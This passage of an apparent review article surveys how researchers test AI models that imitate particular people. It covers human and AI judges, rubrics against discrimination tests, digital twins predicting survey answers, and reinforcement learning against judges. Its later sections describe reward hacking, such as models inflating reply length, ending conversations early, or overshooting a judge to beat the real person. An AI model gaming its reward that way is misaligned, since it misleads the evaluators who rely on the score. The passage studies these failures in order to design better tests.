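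Opus presumably drew on the same memory of a user's writing to produce the comment and to judge it. Anything missing from that memory would be missing from the imitation, and Opus wouldn't detect the omission when judging. This is a good reason not to let a model judge its own imitation of someone. The question also favoured the imitations, because the researchers asked for a human author. Opus might have rejected many of them if asked whether an AI had written them.

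### Models that contain the answer but don't give it

Researchers can look inside smaller AI judges, which lets them see more directly than with people when a judge has information but doesn't use it. Laubrock studied six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (large models have hundreds of billions or more). The models read three kinds of German text: chat messages cut to 25 words, newspaper articles, and summaries of textbook chapters. People wrote some of the texts of each kind, and AI wrote the rest.

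Laubrock asked the model whether a person or an AI had written the text, and also used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. If the probe can separate human texts from AI texts, those numbers contain information about the source, whatever the model answers.

The probes did well, with a typical d' of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper articles and 3.70 for the summaries. Most of the models' answers were close to chance, and some were well below it. The finished version of Qwen3 8B, for example, had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper articles, which means it tended to get the answer backwards. The trace was easy to detect, since a program that only counted words separated the texts at least as well as the probes did.

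Part of the problem arises in post-training, when developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Laubrock compared each model before and after this stage. The d' of the answers fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average, with a margin of error of about 0.23. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, dropped from 1.64 to 0.68 on the summaries. Results varied widely across comparisons, and rewording the question could change an individual result considerably.

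The models seem to have relied on the wrong cues to identify AI writing. With the chat messages, most of them treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but the AI messages in that collection used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Adding 16 correctly labelled examples to the prompt helped in most cases, but some models still scored below chance.

No single set of clues would have worked for every kind of text. A probe trained on the newspaper articles tended to put the chat messages in the wrong order. After Laubrock trained one model further on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, its answers improved on the newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed on the chat messages. As with the people who had learned that AI answers are long, training judges on one kind of imitation can make them worse at spotting another.

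These results don't contradict Desai and colleagues, who tested far larger models on documents that averaged about 750 words. They matter because many researchers use small open-weight models as judges to save money. If such a judge can't tell a persona from the person, it may well be because the judge is too weak to detect the differences.

### What a pass means

In a discrimination test, a judge's success is stronger evidence than a judge's failure. If one judge reliably picks out the real answers, the texts must differ. If a hundred judges do no better than chance, then those judges didn't find a difference, given that question and that much information about the target. This result puts an upper limit on the judges' sensitivity, but not on how different the texts are.

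Researchers should limit their conclusions to the judges and conditions they tested. The email study supports the conclusion that a few acquaintances who read wording without context had a d' somewhere below 0.9. Calling the emails indistinguishable from the person's own would be a claim about every possible judge, including ones that didn't exist when the study took place.

Even the limit is informative only if the judges could have rejected a bad imitation. The email study checked this with plain Llama, and Collins's second test did so with non-specialists' answers. In both cases, the judges who accepted the good imitation had rejected bad ones. The general readers of literary excerpts never saw an imitation that a competent judge would certainly reject, so their indifference to the prompted imitations could mean that the imitations were good or that the readers weren't paying attention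 to style.

A pass is more convincing when the judge is stronger, but a strong judge's success in telling the model from the person needs as much scrutiny as another judge's failure to do so. The classifier that separated 92.5% of the pairs with GPT-5 relied heavily on punctuation and typing errors, and every answer in those pairs was correct. An editor could easily remove many of these differences without changing the substance of any answer.

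## Which method catches an imitation that has the voice but not the views?

With either method, a judge who attends to the target's views can catch a shallow imitation that a judge who goes by style might miss. An invented example with five features shows how large the difference can be.

### Five features and two imitations

Suppose a judge scores every answer on five features. Four concern style, such as vocabulary and rhythm, and the fifth is how well the answer's opinion matches the target's. The target's answers average 0 on each feature. Scores vary from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1, independently for each feature.

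A shallow imitation slightly exaggerates the target's style, averaging 0.5 on each of the four style features, but gets the target's opinion badly wrong, averaging −2 on the view feature. A rubric that adds up the five marks gives it 4 × 0.5 − 2 = 0, the same as the target's own answers. The rubric total therefore has a d' of 0, even though the imitation differs from the target on every feature.

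More generally, suppose the judge gives feature i a weight of wᵢ, and real answers score higher than imitations on it by δᵢ. Then:

d' = Σ wᵢδᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²)

Here δ is −0.5 for each of the four style features and 2 for the view. Sensitivity is highest when the weights are proportional to the δs, so excess style counts against an answer. That gives d' = √(4 × 0.5² + 2²) = √5, or about 2.24.

Suppose a second imitation has the right views and matches the target on three of the style features. It scores 2 below the target on the fourth because of one detail that sounds like a machine, such as using surnames for the colleagues Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry".

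| What the judge goes by | Shallow imitation: d' | Correct in a two-choice test | Right views, one tell: d' | Correct in a two-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five features, ideally weighted | 2.24 | 94% | 2.00 | 92% |
| The view only | 2.00 | 92% | 0 | 50% |
| The total of all five | 0 | 50% | 0.89 | 74% |
| The total of the four style features | −1.00 | 24% | 1.00 | 76% |

The percentages apply equally to ratings, because two-choice accuracy equals the AUC of the ratings when judges use the same evidence. The result in this example therefore depends only on what the judge looks at.

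A judge who goes by style picks the shallow imitation over the real person 76% of the time. An ideal judge catches the shallow imitation 94% of the time, but catches the one with the right views almost as often, so the builder can't tell from a high success rate which kind of imitation they have made. The rubric total is even less useful, because the shallow imitation scores two points higher than the one with the right views.

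Exact cancellation would be rare, and a different rubric would avoid it. If the view counted for half of the total, d' for the shallow imitation would rise from 0 to 1.34, which corresponds to ranking 83% of pairs correctly. The rubric could also score style by how closely it matches the target's habits, so that exaggerating them lowers the score. Wang and colleagues use a style item of this kind. A reply that matches only easy surface cues, such as being short or blunt, gets at most 0.4 out of 1, and smooth generic prose usually gets no more than 0.6.

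Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes a measure that treats a reversed judge as one who can see a difference:

advantage = |2 × accuracy − 1|

Against the shallow imitation, the judge who goes by the view has an advantage of 0.84. The judge who goes by style has an advantage of 0.52, despite usually choosing wrongly. Only the judge who adds everything up has an advantage of 0. Brunet suggests reporting both the average judge and the best one, since the gap between them is informative. Neither figure shows whether the imitation differs from the person in its views or in its punctuation.

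### Different content, same authenticity

The *Question Time* study comes close to testing whether ordinary judges notice a person's views. Herbold and colleagues asked participants who saw a panellist's real reply beside the imitation which was more authentic and whether the two were similar in content. Participants rated about half of the pairs dissimilar and about a third similar.

If raters had penalised the imitation for those differences, it should have scored higher on authenticity when its content was closer to the panellist's. The rank correlation between similarity and rated authenticity was −0.16, so if anything it scored slightly lower. This may be because two similar replies give a rater little reason to prefer either one. Since raters favoured the imitation overall, similarity would have reduced its lead.

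Knowing the panellist didn't seem to help either. Among raters who saw a biography and were reasonably familiar with them, authenticity ratings had almost the same distribution as in the full sample.

An imitation can differ in content from the real reply without getting the person's views wrong. A politician can defend the same policy with different arguments on different days, and some of the real replies never answered the question. The study also lacks a baseline for content, such as the same panellist's replies to the same question on two occasions. Still, the raters saw that many of the imitations differed in content from the real replies, and gave this almost no weight when judging authenticity.

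### Models with the voice and the wrong opinions

*HumanLM* gives a clear example of shallow imitation. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to reproduce people's actual comments, reviews and emails, and gave it new material to respond to. An AI judge compared each response with what the person had written and scored how well the main points matched. The fine-tuned model averaged 6.5 out of 100, compared with 9.5 for the same model without fine-tuning. It copied people's tone well, but its responses were too long and often took the opposite side from the person it was imitating.

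The judge in that study had the person's real reply as a reference, so it didn't need to know the person. It could also score belief, value and stance separately from how the response was expressed. In a smaller test, 111 people wrote their own reply to a Reddit post and then rated how similar three models' attempts were to it. They were the best placed to judge whether a model had captured their view, because they had just written it down.

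Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, find a similar split in models that imitate a period rather than a person. They ask models to write as, say, an American fashion writer of the 1870s would. One program measures how closely the result resembles human prose of the period, and an AI judge separately assesses whether its substance fits the writer's situation. Higher is better on both scales, and the substance scale puts the average real passage at 90:

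| Model | Style | Substance in writing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on period texts | 88.4 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 28.7 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.7 | 71.4 |

The fine-tuned model scores much higher than the newer models on style but well below them on substance. Fine-tuning improved its substance in writing tasks, but its score on questions of knowledge and inference fell from 68.9 to 62.7. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving the style score much weight, because fine-tuning raises it easily.

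A judge could reject some of their foils only by considering the views they express. One question asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the answer should be the one the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have given in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had taken the lead before Macaulay was involved. One foil comes from an 1882 report by the colonial government, which describes Macaulay's influence as decisive. A person wrote it in the colonial period, so a judge looking only for signs of a machine would have no reason to reject it.

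The newest models also overdo the style, like the shallow imitation in the invented example. In the nineteenth-century dialogue they write, characters say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and the women can be exaggeratedly pious.

Some measures of persona fidelity deliberately leave out views. Konnelly and colleagues define eight types of customer by how often they hedge, use filler words, write in capitals and so on. They then measure whether two conversations by the same simulated customer resemble each other more than conversations by different customers. This is a sensible test of whether a simulated customer has a consistent voice, but a model could get a perfect score whatever opinions it expressed.

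### Predicting answers the person has already given

Researchers test views most directly by withholding some of a person's survey answers, asking the model to predict them, and counting how often it is right. This method doesn't need judges to rate resemblance, and the model gets no credit for imitating the person's voice because it only has to choose which box the person ticked.

People don't always answer the same question the same way, however. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, therefore had 1,052 American adults answer the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The participants had also spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running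 survey of American attitudes. The researchers removed questions that overlapped heavily with the material they gave the model.

The right-hand column below uses a scale on which 0 is the score for always predicting the most common answer and 100 is people's agreement with themselves:

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers | On the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0 |
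| Demographics | 60.4% | 5 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100 |

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the person's retest consistency, which would give the best of these simulations 92%. But the same division gives 75% to a program that predicts the most common answer for everyone. The 0–100 scale, which runs from a generic guess to the person's own consistency, is fairer. On that scale, the model got two-thirds of the way with interview and survey answers, but with demographics it barely improved on the generic guess.

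A model's accuracy at predicting a person's answers can exceed that person's retest consistency. If someone gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, their answers on two occasions will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 80% of the time.

Correct predictions don't show that the model reasons as the person does. Decision trees, a conventional statistical method that uses no language model, reached 72.6% using demographics and the other survey answers. They had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question they were predicting, but they still show how well a program can predict views from other views without any account of why a person holds them.

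Adding people's interview and survey answers did not improve predictions of their behaviour, so a model can have much of what someone says they believe and still not predict accurately what they would do. In economic games with real money, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, while people's own error on a retest was 0.21.

### When the questions are really new

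Attitudes to one social question tend to predict attitudes to another, which made the task somewhat easier for Park and colleagues. Models of individuals do much worse on new questions that are less like any the person has already answered.

Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset with more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), digital twins built from it were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% of the retest figure. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the people in the dataset to join 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared their responses with their twins' on 164 measures.

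Accuracy in this study depends on the size of the error. A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. The last column converts the correlations into the chance that the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order, using 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes bell-shaped answers:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers | Pairs of people in the right order |
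|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 | 56% |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 | 55% |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 | 53% |
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 | 50% |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts improved accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be chance. The correlation improved more, but from a low base. (A model that knew nothing still scored above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

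Two sets of twins can be equally accurate but differ in correlation. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins that know only the background might answer 3 for both, while better-informed twins answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of twins are wrong by one point each time, but only the second pair shows who feels less in control.

The correlation has to be calculated across people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes this from the correlation across one person's answers to many questions, which can be high even for a twin with no individuality. If nearly everyone agrees with one statement and rejects another, a model that gives the average answers for everyone will reproduce most people's profiles quite well.

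Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, which did at least as well as the alternatives they tried, including newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro. They didn't test anything as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, so part of the gap between their findings and Park's may come from the model. The difference between the old and new questions seems a more likely explanation, because giving the model more information about Park's participants didn't improve its predictions of how they played the economic games.

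A person's writing can be an even weaker guide than their survey answers. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three open-weight models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as each person. The models weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them. Their average errors looked acceptable because most people score near the middle of each trait, and the models' answers tended to stay there too. GPT-4 had trouble inferring a person's traits from the posts, but when the researchers gave it the trait scores directly, it could turn them into fairly consistent answers, at least for extraversion and neuroticism. These are old models, and current ones may be better at inferring traits from posts.

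### Too much persona, or too little

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, measure caricature in two steps. They first have a model write 100 answers on a topic as a particular type of person and 100 as simply "a person", and train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it can't, the persona has had no effect and there is nothing to exaggerate. Otherwise, they place the answers on a line that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona, and calculate:

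exaggeration = (a − b) / (c − b)

Here a is the average position of the persona's answers on the topic, b is the average for answers on the topic with no persona, and c is the average for the persona's answers with no topic. A score of 1 means that the persona's answers on the topic are as much about the persona as its answers with no topic. For example, GPT-4 wrote about computers when it answered as "a person", but about identity-related issues when it answered as a nonbinary person.

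The same measure could detect a model of Dennett that turned a question about gardening into one about consciousness. But it compares the model only with itself, so it can't distinguish a caricature from a faithful model of someone who brings everything back to one subject.

Peng and colleagues compare their twins with the real people. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible answers, the fully informed twins' answers differed on average by 0.252 from the real person's, by 0.175 from those of the model with no persona, and by 0.132 from those of a twin that knew only the person's demographics. The fully informed twins were therefore closer to a stereotype of the person, and even to the model with no persona, than to the person. Their answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 measures.

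A persona can also have too little effect, and a good score in an interview can hide this. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had models play the characters from there. They interviewed each character at intervals, and an AI judge marked the answers against the character's knowledge, relationships and traits. This rubric covers far more than manner, and average marks ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100.

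For each of 3,846 decisions in the stories, the researchers also removed the character's personality, kept the name, location and memories, and asked the same model what to do. A judge placed the original action and the new one on a five-step scale, with giving way at one end and crossing a line by force or deception at the other. The personality demonstrably changed the action's place on the scale in fewer than one in five decisions.

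The model's default was already acceptable for the character in about three cases out of four, so often no change was needed. In about one case in six, though, the model held back by default where the character would have pressed on. The interview marks didn't predict how much a character's personality affected its choices. The characters are fictional, and the scale measures only how hard they push, so a different action of equal force counts as no change. But the same comparison would be easy to make for a model of a real person, by checking which answers change when the builder removes the persona.

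### Taking the style out before judging

One way to tell apart the two imitations in the invented example is to have a separate model rewrite the real answer and the imitation in the same plain prose before anyone judges them. If the rewriting removes every difference in style without changing the opinions, a judge can still catch the shallow imitation 92% of the time, but the judge's success rate against the imitation with the right views falls to 50%.

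No published test of a model of an individual seems to have done this. Hanania did roughly the opposite by telling the models what to argue, which left style as the main difference.

Style can carry meaning that a paraphrase may lose. Underwood and colleagues compare an 1888 textbook, which calls the heartbeat "the real cause" of blood flow, with a modern model that calls it "the primary driver". The first phrase implies a single cause and the second does not, but a rewriting program might treat them as equivalent. Sarcasm is riskier to paraphrase. *HumanLM* gives the example of someone who disagrees by writing "well, what a promising start", which a careless paraphrase would turn into praise.

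The rewriting model could also nudge both answers towards its own opinions, making the imitation look more faithful than it is. To check for this, the target could read the rewritten version of their own answer and say whether they still agree with it.

### Does a question about views beat a choice?

No published study seems to compare a view-specific rubric item with a discrimination test on the same models of people. The closest study, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025), is again about a period rather than a person. It used passages from 1905 to 1914 on subjects people understood differently then, such as beri-beri, a disease many blamed on a fungus. Three experts read models' answers to questions about these subjects one at a time and judged whether a writer in 1914 could plausibly have written them.

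The experts found this difficult and often had to look things up. They agreed 79% of the time, for a kappa of 0.55, and accepted 80% of the answers from a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. A second group of experts saw a real passage with three models' answers and tried to pick the real one. They chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. Counting only those choices, they picked the real passage 65% of the time, for a d' of about 0.54.

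The first group never judged any real passages, so we can't conclude that the choice test caught an imitation that the single judgements missed. The first group's d' would be 0 if they had also accepted 80% of real passages, and 0.80, higher than in the choice test, if they had accepted 95%. The two groups also answered different questions.

In the invented example, rating the view alone works exactly as well as choosing by the view alone, and much better than choosing by general impression. This assumes that raters can judge views separately from style, and the halo effect suggests that they often can't. If half of the imitation's advantage in style carries over into its score for views, the d' of the view item falls from 2 to 0.71, and the item ranks only 69% of pairs correctly.

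A discrimination test can also focus on views, with a question such as "Which of these is closer to the target's opinions?" A judge who knows those opinions well should do slightly better with this question than with a rating item about views, because choosing between two answers avoids the ties and shifting standards that weaken single ratings. A judge who doesn't know them will struggle with both, because seeing two opinions side by side doesn't reveal which is the target's.

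It helps that judge more to be told which answer is real and asked whether the other one takes the same position, as the AI judge in *HumanLM* is. The judge then has a reference to mark against and nothing to identify, so this is neither a discrimination test nor an ordinary rubric rating. The method still needs a baseline, because if the target answered the same questions twice, some of their second answers would count as taking a different position. A model can't reasonably be expected to do better than that.

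## What happens when a model is trained against each kind of test?

A judge's score can serve as a reward in training. The model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, a process called reinforcement learning. This tests the score severely because of what researchers call reward hacking. After enough training, the model gives whatever answers score highest, including ones the designers never imagined, and anything the score doesn't measure can get worse unnoticed.

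Rubrics and discrimination tests should go wrong in different ways. Suppose someone who dislikes a proposal writes "bad idea" half the time and "not a good start" the other half, while the model writes "bad idea" 80% of the time. A rubric that gives "bad idea" a 5 and "not a good start" a 4 will teach the model to write "bad idea" every time. A discriminator, which is a program trained to tell real answers from the model's, learns instead that "bad idea" is a sign of the model. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the reward that an ideal discriminator would give to answer y to question x:

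reward = log(τ(y|x) / q(y|x)) + c(x)

Here τ is how often the target gives that answer, q is how often the imitations do, and c is the same for every answer to the question. Without c, "bad idea" earns ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 and "not a good start" earns ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92, so training shifts the model towards "not a good start". Once the model uses both phrases equally often, both earn 0 and shifting further would not raise its reward.

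This works only if the discriminator is updated as the model changes. A fixed discriminator would keep giving "not a good start" a reward of 0.92 until the model wrote nothing else.

### Rewarding replies that pass for the person's

Wang and colleagues call their method Turing-RL. They first fine-tune Qwen3-8B on people's real replies, then have it write four replies to each new message. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, reads the person's earlier messages and judges each of the four beside the real reply. A score s of 1 means that the real reply is definitely the human's, 7 means that the model's is, and 4 means that the judge can't tell. The reward is:

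reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 1 earns 0, a 4 earns 0.5, and the reward is capped at 0.67 for a 5, 6 or 7. Wang and colleagues added the cap because in early runs the model learned to write replies that the judge found more human than the real ones. The cap removes any incentive to go from 5 to 7. But a 5 still earns more than a 4, so the model earns the most when the judge finds its reply at least slightly more like the person than the real reply. As a second safeguard, Wang and colleagues reduce the reward for replies much longer or shorter than the real one.

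The judge is instructed to compare two replies by rating each against a rubric and subtracting one total from the other. Each reply gets up to one point each for what it responds to, what the writer was trying to do, and style, minus penalties for faults such as sounding like a chatbot. The gap between the totals determines the score, and a gap under 0.25 gives a 4. No criterion covers whether the person holds the opinion expressed, so the opinion affects the score only if it changes what the writer seems to be trying to do.

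In the one complete example that Wang and colleagues print, someone had asked a chatbot where rain comes from, and the chatbot had offered to say more about the water cycle. The person then wrote "is it safe to drink the rain", while the model wrote "What is the water cycle?" The judge gave the person's reply 2.8 and the model's 2.0, for a score of 3 and a reward of 0.33. Most of the gap came from style, where the person got 1.0 and the model 0.3. If the model had asked the same question with full marks for style, the score would have been 4 and the reward 0.5, even though the question would have been no closer to what the person wanted to know.

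In its explanation, the judge wrote that the person consistently types in lowercase and often leaves out question marks. But five of the seven earlier messages it had read begin with a capital letter, and six end with a question mark. The judge may have treated careless typing as a sign of a human writer and then attributed the habit to this person. A single example can't show how often this happens, but a model trained on such verdicts would learn to type more carelessly than the person does.

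### What a 57% win rate means

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in the training, rated the finished Turing-RL model above every alternative, including much larger models without this training. On conversations with chatbots, Turing-RL's average score was about 4.3, above the 4 that means "can't tell".

Human participants then chose between the real reply and a model's, making 600 judgements for each combination of model and source. The similarity-trained model in the table learned from an AI judge's score of how closely its reply matched the real one in content.

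| Training | Chat: model's reply chosen | d' | Reddit: model's reply chosen | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 0.04 | 41% | 0.32 |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 0 | 52% | −0.07 |
| Turing-RL | 57% | −0.25 | 50% | 0 |

The margins of error are five or six percentage points. On chat, Turing-RL's win rate was significantly higher than those of the other two models. On Reddit, it was significantly higher than that of the model trained with fine-tuning alone, but not significantly different from that of the model trained for similarity.

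A perfect imitation would have a win rate of 50%. Turing-RL reached 57% on chat (95% interval 52% to 62%), which Wang and colleagues count as the best chat result. Because the whole interval is above 50%, the model is winning slightly more often than a perfect imitation would, which is not better fidelity. The fine-tuned model had already reached 49% on chat before reinforcement learning began. On this evidence, Turing-RL moved the chat model past the target, while on Reddit, where the fine-tuned model had room to improve, it raised the win rate to 50%.

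The six people who judged each pair tended to agree about which reply looked real, but the real one and the model's won about equally often, so the overall win rate was 49%. The margin of error implies that the win rates for individual pairs had a standard deviation of about 0.31, whereas random guessing would have given about 0.20. Two sets of genuine replies from the same person could produce the same pattern.

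Wang and colleagues advise treating the human results as support for broad trends, especially on Reddit, where the material was harder to judge. They also note that they trained only one small model on two kinds of conversation, and that a model can learn to exploit its judge's blind spots. The human study partly eases that last concern for fluency and tone, but less so for views, since many of the chat messages are questions like the one about rain.

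### Rewarding similarity to the real reply

The similarity judge picks out one to three key points in the real reply, scores how well the model's reply reflects each, averages those scores and subtracts a penalty for unsupported or irrelevant additions. With Sonnet as the judge, training on this reward made the model barely harder to tell from the person. Turing-RL matched the similarity-trained model on similarity without being trained for it.

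That level of similarity was low, however. One version of Turing-RL scored 4.7 out of 100 on chat and 3.3 on Reddit, so most of its replies made different points from the real ones. We can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the model, because there is no score for the same person answering twice.

Similarity training can also improve indistinguishability. It raised the human win rate on Reddit from 41% to 52%. When Wang and colleagues tried the chat-trained models on conversations about tasks such as booking a ride, Sonnet's average score was 3.27 after fine-tuning, 3.65 after similarity training and 3.86 after Turing-RL, so similarity training achieved almost two-thirds of Turing-RL's improvement over fine-tuning.

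In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to continue everyday conversations between unnamed speakers. They rewarded it for matching the meaning of the real reply and for including all its information. The reward rose to about 1.8 out of 2 when the model could reason before answering. But in a comparison on 100 samples, human annotators never preferred the trained model's replies to the real ones, while they had preferred the model's replies from before this training 36.5% of the time. The trained model had become wordy and over-accommodating, adding affirmations and tangents.

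Gandhi and colleagues gave marks for completeness, and their main similarity reward had no separate penalty for adding material, so a long reply that mentioned everything was a safe choice. Their judge was the same small model they were training. For their similarity reward, Wang and colleagues used a far larger judge, penalised additions and limited length. Even so, GPT-5's long replies scored especially well for similarity on Reddit in their results, probably because they happened to cover more of the key points.

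Gandhi and colleagues got better results without a judge. They trained the model to assign a high probability to the words people had written, and rewarded its reasoning only when the reasoning raised that probability. Annotators preferred this model's replies 49.75% of the time. The same idea worked less well for Wang and colleagues, whose version left out part of the original method.

A similarity reward can also target a person's views directly. *HumanLM* has the model state a person's likely belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and manner of communicating, and rewards it when these fit the real reply. The judge scores several attempts together because, if it scored them separately, it might give full marks to both a vague description and a precise one. The gain over the best alternative was modest. Among the people who compared the models' replies with their own, 55.9% rated this model's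 replies "mostly similar" or "nearly identical", compared with 45.0% for the alternative.

### Rewarding specificity and consistency

Wang and colleagues used another rubric, for specificity, only in evaluation. Half its marks are for engaging with the exact conversation and half are for fitting what the person has said before. On chat, Qwen3.5-397B scored highest and Turing-RL second, both above the real person. On Reddit, GPT-5, Qwen3.5-397B and the real person scored highest. Yet in the discrimination test, Sonnet judged GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B barely more human than the small untrained model, and their replies tended to be wordy and hedged. Training on the specificity score would therefore risk rewarding a style that had already done poorly in the discrimination test.

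Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained on consistency with a written persona. They had noticed that simulated patients with depression could seem cured after a few turns of conversation. Their reward is based on whether an AI judge finds each line consistent (1) or inconsistent (0) with the persona, and the average over T lines gives the consistency score:

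consistency = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_T) / T

Training improved this score by 58.5% for an open-ended conversation partner, 20.6% for a student and 37.6% for a patient. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may penalise justified changes of tone or opinion, which help make a person realistic. The formula can also reward empty lines. "Ah, that's a tough one" could get full marks every time because it makes no claim that could contradict anything. The study didn't compare the trained characters with real people, so its gains in consistency are little evidence of greater realism.

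Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, measured how role-play training affected variety. They had models answer a personality questionnaire as each of 1,144 personas, then compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans. Coverage is the share of the real people with at least one simulated person nearby, where "nearby" is set by the distance to each real person's nearest human neighbours. It was 0.64 for Qwen3-32B, 0.56 after fine-tuning on characters and 0.38 for a related model that had also had reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model was the researchers' own approximation of a missing stage, so the steps are not perfectly matched. The rewards in the reinforcement learning stage also differed from Abdulhai's, so the fall can't be attributed to consistency training in particular.

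Xiao and colleagues show how a fidelity score can encourage caricature. They counted personas as faithful if those assigned a high level of a trait scored above those assigned a low level. A model can achieve this by pushing the two groups to opposite ends of the scale. Every model with a fidelity correlation above 0.9 separated the groups by more than six standard deviations, while real groups of people usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5.

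### Discriminators that learn during training

Turing-RL's judge stays the same throughout training, as a rubric's does. Several teams have instead trained a small discriminator and kept updating it.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, built a model that simulates chatbot users. With a fixed discriminator, the model reached the maximum reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and ending conversations sooner. They then retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the model's latest conversations, so it learned to recognize tricks that had worked in the previous round. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found the same contrast when training one AI model to imitate another. Answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps against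 a fixed discriminator, but training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

Retraining the discriminator can also make a model's output more varied. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, simulated users of a mental health chatbot and trained a new discriminator in each of three rounds. This restored much of the varied vocabulary that fine-tuning had removed, because repeated phrases are easy for a discriminator to catch. But in a toy experiment by Ye and colleagues, a model too simple to reproduce every peak of a distribution concentrated on the ones it could. By analogy, a limited model of someone who is usually sarcastic and occasionally earnest might learn only the sarcasm, and a judge who saw one reply at a time would be unlikely to notice.

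### Which blind spots are safer to train against?

The invented imitation with five features exaggerated each of four style features by 0.5 and missed the target's view by 2. Training it on the rubric total could push each style feature up to 1.5, giving it a total of 4, while the target gets 0. Training it against a discriminator that is given only the style features, and keeps learning, would bring all four back to 0. The second model is the better imitation, but its view is as wrong as before, and a judge who goes by style now picks it over the target half the time.

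A discriminator that keeps learning therefore protects better against exaggeration, because it can detect a model that overstates the person's traits as easily as one that understates them. A fixed discriminator, such as Turing-RL's judge, provides only part of this protection. But training against a discriminator leaves the faults it can't detect, and people may well miss them too. Rubric hacking often produces something a reader would notice, such as the wordy replies that never won a comparison. If a model trained successfully against a discriminator that doesn't test for the person's views, the result would be a shallow imitation that is harder to catch.

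Adding a second reward can cover part of the gap. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) pairs a reward for good accompaniment with a discriminator that penalises unrealistic ways of earning it. Gul and colleagues reward their simulated users for conveying everything they want from the chatbot as well as for sounding natural. Because a model can satisfy the reward for conveying everything by paraphrasing its list of requirements, they gave the model a vaguer description than the judge had. Someone building a model of a person could similarly combine a discriminator with *HumanLM*'s reward for stance, and withhold some of the person's real opinions from training to check whether the model has learned to predict them.

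## How should a study combine the two methods?

Suppose the target is a newspaper columnist who has published for twenty years and agrees to take part. The protocol below applies a choice test and a rubric rating to the same set of answers. The numbers of questions and judges are examples, but the same arithmetic applies to any study of this kind.

### New questions, answered twice

After the builder finishes the model, someone else writes 36 questions on subjects that the columnist probably has opinions on but has never covered, and searches the old columns to confirm that they don't cover them. If the columnist has often written about road tolls but never about museums, one question might be whether museums should charge tourists more than residents.

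The questions must not contain the columnist's own wording. In the study of bloggers, Sawant found that a model with no other information about the blogger got a "same author" verdict 50% of the time when the prompt included the first sentence of the blogger's real post, but 22% when it included a neutral summary instead. The leaked wording also reversed the measured effect of giving the model five sample posts. The samples raised the share of the blogger's traits in the model's output from 38% to 43% with neutral summaries, but appeared to lower it from 59% to 51% with leaked sentences.

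When the test is about views, even a neutral summary can reveal the answer. For example, "The writer argues that museums should be free" contains none of the columnist's phrasing, but it states the opinion the model is supposed to predict. A question should name the subject without stating the writer's position.

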